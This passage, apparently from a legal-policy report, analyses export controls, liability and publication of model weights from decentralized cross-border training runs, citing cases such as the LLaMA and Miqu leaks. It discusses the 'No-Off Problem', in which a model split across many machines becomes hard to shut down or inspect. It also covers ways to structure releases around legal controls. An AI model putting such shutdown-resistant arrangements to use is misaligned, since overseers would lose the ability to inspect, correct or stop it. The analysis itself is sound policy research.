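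The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. A developer publishing a listed model for the first time might therefore still need a license, though a simplified one. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese participant in a cross-border run could already face this requirement if the model or the training method is on the list.

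### Why published weights fall outside US export law

In the United States, publication takes most technology out of the export regulations. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, whether through a public website, an open library, an open conference or a subscription that anyone can buy. A developer can therefore post a model for free download, under a licence that lets people share it, without asking BIS. This is settled for models of any size.

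The exclusion does not cover weights whose licence forbids people to pass them on, even if thousands of people have the model. BIS has also made exceptions to the exclusion, so it still controls published encryption software that doesn't meet extra conditions, and files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Offering encryption software for download to people abroad can itself be an export. Because the exclusion is the regulator's choice, BIS could try to write a similar exception for the weights of powerful models, and open models could lose their protection.

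### The First Amendment argument

A developer could challenge such an exception under the First Amendment, arguing that a licence to publish is a prior restraint (a requirement that an official approve speech before the public can receive it). US courts rarely accept prior restraints, and they generally expect a quick decision and judicial review.

Encryption is the closest precedent. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

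This reasoning may not extend to weights. People write and read source code, but a training program produces weights, and nobody can read an idea from billions of numbers. The government could argue that it is regulating what the file does, not what it expresses. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing them is an ordinary way to share results. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, which would also make the system more likely to survive in court.

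Anthropic's customer made a related argument in its lawsuit over the June directive. A statute the president uses to impose sanctions bars the government from restricting "informational materials", but the Export Control Reform Act has no such clause, so the argument is weaker against BIS than it would be against the Treasury.

The First Amendment would help only some members of a cross-border run. It limits only the US government, so it offers no protection from French or Singaporean controls, and the Supreme Court has held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under it. A First Amendment argument also fits public release better than private transfers between nodes, because the developer is not addressing the public in a private transfer.

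### A run in the United States, France and Singapore

A hypothetical run has one node in each of these countries, each with a different owner. Every node holds a full copy of the model, as in Covenant-72B. The owners keep the weights private until the run ends, and the run uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

In December 2026, with no weight control enforced, the US node could send its partners the whole model without a licence. The transfer would be an export, but of an unlisted item. BIS would still restrict the transfer if, for example, a recipient was on a US blacklist or wanted the model for military intelligence in a listed country.

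If the 2025 rule were in force, most of the answers would follow directly from its text. The table assumes that all three nodes use advanced chips covered by US export rules and that the model's training has passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Event | Legal category | Licence under the 2025 rule | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US node sends the full model to a newcomer in France | Export | Needed unless the owner meets the security conditions; BIS would normally approve | Clear from the text |
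| The US node sends the full model to a newcomer in Singapore | Export | Needed; BIS would normally refuse a Singaporean owner | Clear from the text |
| The French node sends the full model to a newcomer in Singapore | Reexport | The same | Clear from the text |
| The US owner gives a Singaporean volunteer in the US access to the weights | Deemed export | Needed, unless the volunteer works for a company from a favoured country | Clear if weights are technology, as the rule assumed |
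| The US node sends a pseudo-gradient to Singapore | Probably an export of controlled technology | Probably needed | Inference |
| The Singapore node calculates its own next copy | Probably not an export | None for the calculation; needed to send the copy on | Inference |

The security conditions, which BIS wrote for commercial data centres, would have excluded most volunteers. They included storage on machines that hold no other organization's data, and either constant guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. A volunteer in Lyon with a rack of chips would have had to apply for a licence, although BIS would probably have granted it.

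#### Pseudo-gradients

One could argue that a pseudo-gradient is not a set of parameters, because it contains only changes to the weights and nobody could run a model from it alone.

The other nodes already hold the previous version of the weights, so they need only the updates to calculate the new ones. BIS's definition of a parameter, "any value learned during training", is also broad enough to include learned changes. Another provision of Part 734 strengthens the government's case for controlling updates. Any act that causes a release of technology to another person needs the same authorization as an export of that technology to them. A US node that sends an update knowing that a Singaporean partner will use it to produce controlled weights seems to be causing such a release. The regulations contain no rule on partial updates, so this is an inference, but a regulator would have a good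 chance of defending it.

Encrypting the updates would not avoid the need for a licence. Under the regulations, sending properly encrypted technology is not an export if only the sender and the recipient can decrypt it. But the Singapore node has to decrypt the updates to use them, and supplying a key also requires a licence if the supplier knows it will cause an unauthorized release.

#### Foreign copies

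For the first half of this run, no node would hold controlled weights, because training would have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. When the total crossed that threshold, each node would compute the first controlled version itself. The Singapore owner would then hold weights that BIS would normally have refused to let the US owner send, although no complete copy had left the United States.

A company that calculates weights on its own machine is not transmitting them, so its copy is probably not an export. The 2025 rule would still have put that copy under US law because of the chips that produced it. Selling the copy to another company in Singapore would then have been a transfer within the country, and sending it to France would have been a reexport. Either could have needed a licence.

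US jurisdiction can still apply when the foreign nodes use chips that no US rule covers. Foreign technology mixed with controlled US technology falls under the EAR when the US part is worth more than 25% of the total, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations. If one of three equal nodes is in the United States, the US share might be about a third, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate it, because a model update has no market price.

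If a run split the model between nodes, as Pluralis does, the nodes would mostly exchange activations, which are not learned values, but each foreign node would still hold some of the parameters. The 2025 rule set no minimum share of a model, so under a strict reading it would cover even one layer of a controlled model. A court might hesitate to read it that way, since one layer is useless without the others.

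#### France and Singapore

The French and Singaporean owners must also follow their own countries' export controls. The EU's dual-use regulation and Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act both require licences for sending listed technology abroad electronically, and both exempt technology in the public domain. Their lists draw heavily on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 states, which had no entry for model weights in 2025. France and Singapore would therefore have had no obvious legal basis to stop the transfers, apart from general powers over unlisted items with military uses.

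The Singapore node may instead face a control on its hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since November 19, 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, except for qualifying US-owned users.

### Runs that are public from the first step

Now suppose the three owners publish everything as they go. They could post a full checkpoint now and then and the small updates after each round, which would be enough for anyone to follow the run. Posting the full model after every round would be slow. At two bytes per weight, Covenant-72B is about 145 GB, which would take more than three hours to upload at 100 megabits per second, while a round took about 21 minutes.

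Each posted file would count as published if it was open to everyone and its licence allowed sharing. It would not need an export licence, even under the 2025 rule and even if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each new update would fall outside the regulations only once it was public, so a careful organizer would have the nodes fetch updates from the public site instead of sending them to one another before they were posted. Covenant-72B came close to this arrangement by using shared online storage.

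An exclusion for fundamental research might cover the short interval before publication. Technology that arises from research in science, engineering or mathematics is not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. The definition is not limited to universities, so a startup that trains an open model might qualify, though it is uncertain whether BIS would accept a 10²⁶-FLOP training run as fundamental research. The protection ends if the researchers decide not to publish, so a network like Long's could use neither exclusion.

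The third premise is strongest in this situation, but not because the run crosses borders. A company that trained the same model in one American data centre and posted the weights would get the same exclusion. Decentralized training would give the participants a legal advantage only if the United States stopped exempting published weights, because the new rule might not reach the nodes abroad.

### Contributors who live abroad

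US export rules generally apply to the item rather than the person, so an American who runs a node in Paris is mostly in the same position as a French operator there. Either could break the rules by sending controlled weights to Singapore. BIS regulates what Americans do abroad, whether or not the item is controlled, only for a short list of activities: support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and certain military or intelligence users. Helping to train a general-purpose language model is not on the list. BIS can also forbid a named person to take part in particular transactions.

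Congress or the president could probably go further and forbid Americans to contribute to unlicensed runs in any country. International law allows a state to regulate its own nationals abroad, and US sanctions already bind American citizens wherever they live. But the ban would not bind the French and Singaporean owners, who could finish the run without the American if they had enough chips.

### Licences, bans and duties

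Three kinds of rule might apply to a cross-border run: export licences, bans on publication, and duties that begin at a certain amount of training computation. Export licences are the hardest to apply. Before a transfer, the official granting the licence needs to know what is leaving, who will receive it and where, and needs time to decide. Covenant-72B's schedule implies about 5,400 rounds of exchange in 80 days, among participants whom the organizer often knew only by a blockchain account. Anthropic had customer accounts and still could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans.

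A run could comply if an organizer who knew its members got a licence for all of them in advance or excluded foreign nodes, but excluding them would end the cross-border run. Export law can therefore forbid a run like this but is poorly suited to supervising one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. In a data-parallel run, the chokepoint comes before the first foreign node joins.

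A ban on publication is easier to apply because it concerns a single act, wherever the training took place. But if the United States banned the release of a model, a French or Singaporean owner could still post it legally from home, unless their country had the same ban or the US rule also covered foreign-made weights. A company that keeps its only copy in one country does not have this option. For a cross-border run, a ban is therefore about as strict as the rules of the most permissive country involved.

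Borders weaken duties based on computation the least, because the FLOP from all three countries count towards one total. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is, and its extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP apply to both open and closed models. Such a law still needs a provider to carry out the duties, and that provider could still post the weights for anyone to download after assessing the risks and taking the required precautions.

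## Release without a named publisher

Publishing a model's weights means making a complete, working set available to anyone. A developer usually does this under its own name, so a government that objects knows whom to pursue. The fourth premise of the claim is that weights from a decentralized run can be published without anyone whom a court or agency could hold responsible.

A release can lack a named publisher in three ways. Someone may post the complete file under a pseudonym. A project may keep its checkpoints open to everyone throughout training, so that no single upload counts as the release. A network may split the weights among its participants so that nobody ever has the whole set to post.

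### Two leaks and an unconfirmed one

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Within days, a user called "llamanon" posted two of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). The post contained a torrent link, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another so that no single server has to host it. CyberScoop reports that the link spread quickly and that someone asked Meta to add it to the project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

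The model's origin was clear because the uploader, llamanon, had posted it under its real name. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak. Meta also asked GitHub to take down one copy for infringing its copyright. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023) that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive that the company "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked nine questions, including how Meta had vetted researchers and what it had done to track the model's spread, but did not ask who llamanon was.

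The next well-known case began with a model that had no stated maker. On about January 28, 2024, an account named "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. It scored close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model available, on one test. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes how users came to suspect the French company Mistral. The model expected prompts in the format that Mistral used, and one researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it runs on smaller machines.)

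By January 31, Slashdot had reported an explanation from Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2. Establishing the model's origin took about three days, and Mensch had also narrowed the uploader down to one customer's staff. A watermark is a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer, and neither names the employee. Mistral apparently did not try to have the file removed, and Mensch joked that the uploader "might consider attribution".

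In both cases the company settled the matter by admitting that the model was its own. A more recent upload, burner22's *numbat*, was on Hugging Face by the start of November 2026. The anonymous uploader describes it as a checkpoint from an unfinished training run at Anthropic, but the page carries no confirmation from the company. It lists 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. The uploader's evidence is that "numbat" appeared as a codename in source code that leaked from Anthropic in March 2026, and that the files are consistent with one another. But anyone who had read the leaked code could have borrowed the name, and a program can fill consistent files with meaningless numbers. Running the model would at least show whether it can predict text, but the uploader estimates that holding the weights alone takes about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

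### Tracing a model to its parent

An investigator who has two sets of weights can often tell whether one model descends from the other. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights end up unrelated even if the models have the same design. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps most of its weights close to its parent's, so comparing the two files entry by entry shows the resemblance. Anyone can make this comparison if the suspected parent is an open-weight model, but only the owner can if the parent is closed, as in the numbat case.

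Outsiders then have to rely on how the model behaves, as the users who noticed Miqu's prompt format did. A model's answers reveal something about its weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) cites earlier research that recovered one layer of a commercial model from a limited number of queries. But similar answers are weaker evidence of descent than similar weights, because a developer can train a new model on another model's answers without having its weights.

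A model from a run like Covenant-72B would be easy to identify, because the organizers advertise the run and participants have saved checkpoints to compare with the released file. An exact match would also show which round of training the copy came from.

It would be harder to identify the person who posted the weights. A company can put a different mark in each customer's copy, but the nodes in a run like Covenant-72B all have identical weights after each round. The posted file could therefore have come from anyone who took part at that time or followed the shared updates.

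### Linking accounts to people

Contributors to open runs often appear only under online handles, which offer less protection than they used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the team could check the agents' answers. A model summarized each user's posts, and the team removed names, handles and links from the summary. An agent then searched the web for a match. It named the right person for 226 of the users (67%) and the wrong one for 25, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

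The agent also tried to identify scientists from interviews about their use of AI that Anthropic had published with some details removed. It gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists it tried, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, though they could not fully verify them.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their Hacker News profiles were easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages may not care much about anonymity. They also built a system that compares large sets of accounts. When it had to be right 99% of the time, it matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method. It found only 2.8% of matches on the harder task of linking the same person's accounts in different Reddit film communities.

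These methods depend on an account's history of posts, so the results apply better to a regular contributor on a project's forum than to an account with one upload. About one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong, so its answer would give an investigator a lead but not proof. Still, old posts stay online while the tools improve and get cheaper, so a pseudonym that hides a publisher's identity when a model comes out may fail to do so years later.

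A network that pays its participants also has to record who did what. Covenant-72B's contributors earned coins through accounts on a public blockchain. The network that Long proposed in 2024 would record more, giving each contributor transferable credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied. Contributors might also have to put down a deposit, which the network would destroy if a check showed that their work was wrong.

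Blockchain records are usually permanent and open to anyone, but they identify accounts, not people. To link an account to a name, an investigator needs a record from outside the blockchain, such as an identity check at the exchange where the owner sold the coins. Covenant-72B's participants would have left similar records when they bought or rented their chips and opened their Cloudflare accounts.

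The payment records also cover only training, so investigators could use them to list the accounts that probably had a copy of the model at a given time, but not to identify the account that posted it.

### Checkpoints open from the start

When a project posts checkpoints throughout its training run, it is hard for a regulator to say which upload counts as the publication, even if the publisher is known. Nous Research's Psyche network, for example, keeps its successive uploads in a public account belonging to the PsycheFoundation.

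Covenant-72B was trained in roughly 5,400 rounds, so each round added about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.02% of the total. If the team had posted a checkpoint after every round, no upload would have been noticeably better than the one before it.

A rule based on computation can still be applied when a developer posts successive versions of a model, because exactly one upload takes the total past the threshold. A rule based on what a model can do is harder to apply. The developer would have to test each version before posting it, and by the time one failed, a version almost as capable would already be public.

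A new version of a model can become public without anyone uploading it. Suppose one participant posts the full model after round 1,000 and 20 others post their updates from round 1,001. The first has published an older model, and each of the others has published a file that nobody can run by itself, but anyone who downloads all 21 files can calculate the newer model. The participants have still published that model, even if they divided the act between them, because 21 accounts posted the files and somebody designed the system so that the files would fit together.

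### Weights that nobody holds in full

Pluralis has proposed a network in which each node holds only one stage of the model, so there is no complete file to post. The reason is commercial, since a contributor's share in the model has value only if nobody can take the weights.

Splitting the model among participants isn't enough to prevent one of them from collecting all of it. If a model has 32 stages and the network assigns each newcomer to one at random, a participant who kept leaving and rejoining under new names would see all 32 after about 130 attempts on average, and could put them together.

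Long and colleagues try to stop participants from piecing together the model from stages copied at different times. Their method constantly changes the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers the same. Suppose two neighbouring stages each multiply their input by one number, the first by 6 and the second by 0.5, so together they multiply by 3. The network picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first stage's weight by it and divides the second's by it. The weights become 12 and 0.25, which still give 3. Later it does the same with 5, and they become 60 and 0.05. A participant who copied the first stage before this second change (12) and the second stage after it (0.05) gets 0.6 instead of 3, so the copy is useless.

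In a real model, the network uses a large random matrix instead of a single number, and the neighbouring nodes discard it after each change. To fit old and new pieces together, a participant would need the product of all the matrices used in between. The two neighbours do know the latest matrix, so the network makes newcomers wait for two changes before they join.

In tests on two small open-weight models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on prediction quality, as long as the nodes also kept a high-precision copy of their weights. With a change every 30 seconds, the model took about 3% longer to answer. The changes added 1.6% to training time.

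To see whether someone could repair mismatched pieces, the team assembled a model of 1 billion weights from layers copied at different times. At first it predicted text no better than a model with random weights. The team then trained it to a set level of quality, a perplexity of 20, which took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch.

That is expensive, but it doesn't meet the standard in Long's 2024 paper, which is that extracting a model should cost more than training it again. The test also used one small model and a modest target. A perplexity of 20 is a loss of about 3.0, not far below the 3.28 that a much smaller model reached in the same paper. The cost of recovering a large model at full quality is therefore uncertain.

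The design also assumes that no participant controls more than a small fraction of the machines. Long and colleagues write that security weakens if a large portion is dishonest, but a fairly small portion may be enough. With 32 stages of 30 machines each, a group that secretly owned a tenth of the 960 machines, scattered at random, would have at least one in every stage about a quarter of the time. Its pieces of the model would all come from the same point in training, so they would fit together.

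The paper suggests that a network could confine each participant to a single stage. Enforcing that limit would require knowing which machines belong to the same participant, so somebody would probably have to check identities. The network would then have a gatekeeper and a list of names that a court could request.

The experiments also ran on a single machine that simulated the network. Long and colleagues did not test the design over the internet or against attacks that exploit details such as timing.

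### The no-off problem

A model that exists only inside a network is also hard to shut down, which Long calls the "No-Off Problem". A profitable model could attract new machines as others left. If the network's checks also became good enough to defeat sabotage, Long thinks the only way to stop the model might be physical, such as cutting communication lines.

Long's condition for halting such a model, that all participants withdraw within a short time, is probably too strict, because the model fails as soon as one stage has no machines left. If a random nine-tenths of the 960 machines in the example left at once, there would be about a three in four chance that some stage lost all its copies. The remaining machines could not easily rebuild that stage, because old pieces don't fit new ones. But persuading 860 owners to leave on the same day would be very difficult, and if they left over several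 weeks, the network could move other machines to fill the gaps.

Kryś and colleagues write that anyone can download an open-weight model, but serving it to many users takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large data centres where a government can intervene. A fully decentralized network, by contrast, might have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They find that developers in the field recognize the problem but have no clear solution.

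Long nevertheless argues that such networks would reduce the overall risk from AI, for four reasons. If the largest models needed shared ownership, companies would have less reason to race one another. Small countries could own part of a strong model instead of depending on a foreign supplier. The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for harmful material inserted deliberately. And because nobody could extract the weights, nobody could privately remove the safeguards, as people can with an open-weight model.

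The argument about racing works only if the network grows larger than any company's training effort. The largest decentralized run is hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones, and until a network catches up, it is one more competitor in the race. Long also accepts that participants with more computing power would have more influence over the model, so shared ownership could still leave a few large owners in control.

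Public training data is of limited help because a model can behave in ways that nobody planned. Researchers usually look for such behaviour by studying the model itself, but Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights. They add that the design could help people host harmful services without fear of takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, and that the network publish measurements of its behaviour.

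The argument about safeguards is the strongest of the four. A single malicious person could do less harm with a split model than with a downloaded one. But the protection depends on the owners, who earn money from the model's use. If most of them voted to remove a safeguard, nobody outside the network could reverse the decision.

### An unknown publisher and an absent one

The fourth premise requires an absent publisher, meaning that nobody released the weights. An unknown publisher, someone who released the weights but whom the authorities have not yet identified, is not enough, because that person may be identified later and could then be liable.

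A pseudonymous upload always has a publisher, and the pseudonym at most makes it likely that this one person will go unidentified. Mistral traced one such upload to a customer's staff within three days, while accounts of the LLaMA leak identify the uploader only as "llamanon". Even if the uploader stays hidden, officials may be able to question others involved. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, and after a leak from a decentralized run, officials could put similar questions to the company that organized it.

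Open checkpoints have several publishers, usually with public accounts. Only the split model has no publisher, because nobody publishes it. Long's network therefore supports the claim that people could run a model that a government would struggle to switch off, but not the claim that they can publish one in spite of national controls. The machines' owners would run it, and they might be just as hard to name as an uploader. No such network exists yet. Even in Pluralis's own public runs, the company's servers saved the pieces of the model.

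## Who can be held responsible for publication

Even if investigators find the person who posted a model, a court can punish that person only for breaking a law. Other people who worked on the training run may also be liable, including some who never wanted the model published. The fourth premise of the claim is that nobody would be held responsible for the publication, mainly because so many people take part in a decentralized run.

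### The argument from many contributors

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Decentralized training seems to raise the same problem. Each contributor adds only a little to the model, doesn't know how it will turn out, and doesn't make the decision to publish it. If all of this is true, there seems to be nobody to blame or sue.

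Each contributor adds little. About 17 updates went into each round of Covenant-72B, so one participant supplied about 6% of a round's change, and spare participants could have replaced anyone who left. But the size of a contribution matters only under some laws. A rule based on how much computation each person used will not cover a small contributor, while a rule against sending a controlled file abroad applies to everyone who sends one.

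Contributors also know more than the argument assumes. Organizers usually announce the number of weights and the amount of training text, so a contributor can work out before joining whether a run will pass a computation threshold. Ignorance would be a better defence under a rule about dangerous abilities, because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before its training ends.

In every run that has released a model so far, someone decided to publish it. Even on Psyche, where nodes upload the model automatically, people at Nous Research designed the network to work that way. If one participant leaks a model, that participant made the decision. It is harder to determine whether any law applies to whoever decided.

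### The coordinator

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the person or organization that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Neither definition mentions knowledge or intent.

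The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models that several parties build. If different people or organizations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. A developer who uploads a model to another company's repository, such as Hugging Face, is still the provider. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the act, but they don't bind the courts.

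The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B's training took almost five times as much. Covenant AI released the model under its own name, so it is probably the provider, even though at least 70 accounts contributed. The open licence would free Covenant AI from most documentation duties, but the company would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training text.

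An open licence no longer brings any exemption above 10²⁵ FLOP. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or reasonably foreseeing that it will. A coordinator planning a run of that size would therefore probably have to report it before training began. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

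Some coordinators would fall outside the definition. Hobbyists with no income could argue that they have no commercial activity, which a startup with investors could not easily do. A group that trains someone else's model further normally becomes the provider of the result only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Covenant-72B's machines could have added 15% to DeepSeek-V3's training computation, which would not be enough.

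California's SB 53 is easier to apply to a coordinator but has weaker penalties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The word "initiated" fits a company that starts a run on other people's computers. Even if the company owns few of the chips, a court would probably count a network it directs as computing power it uses. A contributor who supplies a small fraction of the total would not meet the definition.

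A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The startups that run decentralized networks almost certainly have far less revenue than that. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might need further legislation, and a state department must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions.

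Sharing weights with participants would not require the transparency report either, because "deploy" excludes giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it. A leak counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

### Validators and contributors

US export law covers more people than either of these statutes. Under BIS's *Part 764*, no one may "cause or aid, abet, counsel, command, induce, procure, permit, or approve" a violation. Other clauses cover conspiracy, deliberate evasion, and storing, using, financing or transferring an item while knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it.

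How much a person must know depends on the charge. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving intent to break the law. The clause on storing or transferring an item requires knowledge. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, this includes being aware that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. A participant in an open network who avoided finding out where the other nodes were might therefore still "know" that some were abroad. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

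If an update is controlled technology, which is likely but untested, a US contributor who sends it to a foreign node is exporting it, not just helping with someone else's export. In that case, the small size of the contribution is no defence.

A validator might be responsible even if it never transmits the model, because its choices let each round go ahead and the prohibition covers those who "permit" or "approve" a violation. The validator also has good records of which accounts took part, though it may not know the nationality of anyone behind them. If officials told it that some of those accounts belonged to people in a restricted country, it could not easily claim ignorance afterwards.

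A person can be liable for aiding a violation only if there is a violation to aid. The United States currently enforces no control on model weights, so the breadth of the aiding clause matters little to an ordinary training run. It would matter a great deal if the government revived the 2025 rule.

### Token holders

Some networks may have no company to sue but do have coin holders who can vote. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) makes decisions through such votes and carries them out with programs on a blockchain. US courts have considered whether a DAO's members are legally responsible for its actions.

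The clearest judgment concerned Ooki DAO. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had used a company to run a platform for trading with borrowed money, then handed control to a DAO in 2021. Kistner had told supporters that the founders would then be unable to comply if regulators asked them to. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, settled with Bean and Kistner for $250,000 and sued the DAO.

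According to Ifrah Law, the CFTC argued that people who govern the platform together by voting their coins are an unincorporated association, a group with a common purpose that can be sued even though it has no charter. The court agreed and, as Proskauer notes, also upheld the way the CFTC had served the lawsuit on a group with no office.

Nobody defended the DAO in court. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. On June 8, 2023, the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also addressed companies that provided the DAO with web hosting or domain names. Because the court heard only one side, the case is weak evidence of how a contested one would end.

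Two other rulings went further on members' liability. In one, from 2023, a judge found that users suing the earlier version of the DAO over money lost in a hack of the same platform had described a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership is liable for all of its debts. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) points out that, in theory, anyone with voting coins could lose personal assets regardless of how much control they had.

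The second ruling, in November 2024, concerned Lido DAO, which earns fees by pooling people's coins to help run the Ethereum blockchain. An investor who had lost money on Lido's own coins sued the DAO and four venture capital firms. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that the judge relied mainly on the claim that investors had "meaningfully participated" in running the DAO. Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly remained defendants. According to CryptoSlate's *US court rules DAOs can face legal liability under partnership law*, the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, was dismissed from the case because the evidence against it was insufficient. Owning a DAO's coins may therefore not be enough to make an investor liable if the investor takes no part in its decisions.

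In both partnership rulings, the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decided only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, without ordering anyone to pay.

These cases would apply best to Long's proposed network, whose contributors would own shares in the model and vote on changes to it. That arrangement is close to the legal definition of a general partnership, an association of co-owners who carry on a business for profit. Covenant-72B's contributors looked more like paid suppliers, since they earned coins but Covenant AI decided when to release the model. Volunteers who trained a model without running a business would have more protection. In California, for example, membership alone does not make a person liable for a nonprofit association's debts.

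The DAO cases also determine only who is liable when a group has broken a rule. Ooki DAO ran an illegal trading platform, and the plaintiff in the Lido case accused it of selling unregistered securities. Publishing weights broke no comparable US rule in 2026.

### Authors of the software

Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily match them to withdrawals. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, which barred Americans from using it. The government's reason was that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers (Willkie, 2025).

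A federal appeals court rejected the sanctions in November 2024. The statute the Treasury had used lets it block property, and the court held that the program's unchangeable parts were not property because nobody could own or control them. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed everyone's ability to alter those parts. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025.

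Published weights resemble Tornado Cash in that nobody can withdraw or alter all the copies, so a court might reject an attempt to sanction the file itself. But export law does not depend on whether anyone owns a technology, so the ruling would not prevent BIS from controlling weights. A training run still under way is also different, because people keep changing the model and the software. The argument against sanctions would be even weaker for Long's network, since shares in a model are plainly property.

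The ruling also did not protect the program's developers. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial* reports his lawyers' arguments that Tornado Cash did not transmit funds, that Storm never agreed to launder money, and that publishing open-source code is not a service that sanctions can bar. *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, by yyctrader, describes a hearing at which prosecutors replied that Storm had profited from money laundering.

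The two sides also disagree about *Cox v. Sony*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on whether an internet provider is liable for its customers' music piracy. Prosecutors say Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to the conduct in that case (Inner City Press, 2026). The judge postponed a second trial on the two unresolved charges to April 26, 2027 because the request for acquittal was still pending (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). A conviction on both could mean up to 40 years in prison. No appeals court has yet ruled on Storm's case, so it is too early to treat it as a settled rule about developers.

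Even if Storm's conviction stands, it would not make every author of training software liable. Training a model, unlike transmitting money, is not a licensed business, and US export rules generally don't cover software that its author has published. Prosecutors would need to show that an author did more than publish general-purpose code. An author's position would be closer to the one prosecutors describe in Storm's case if they kept maintaining a network's software and earning fees from it after learning that participants were using it to send controlled weights abroad.

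### The person who uploads the file

Uploading a model is a deliberate act, so it would rarely be hard to prove in court that the uploader meant to publish it, but it may be harder to identify a rule that the uploader broke.

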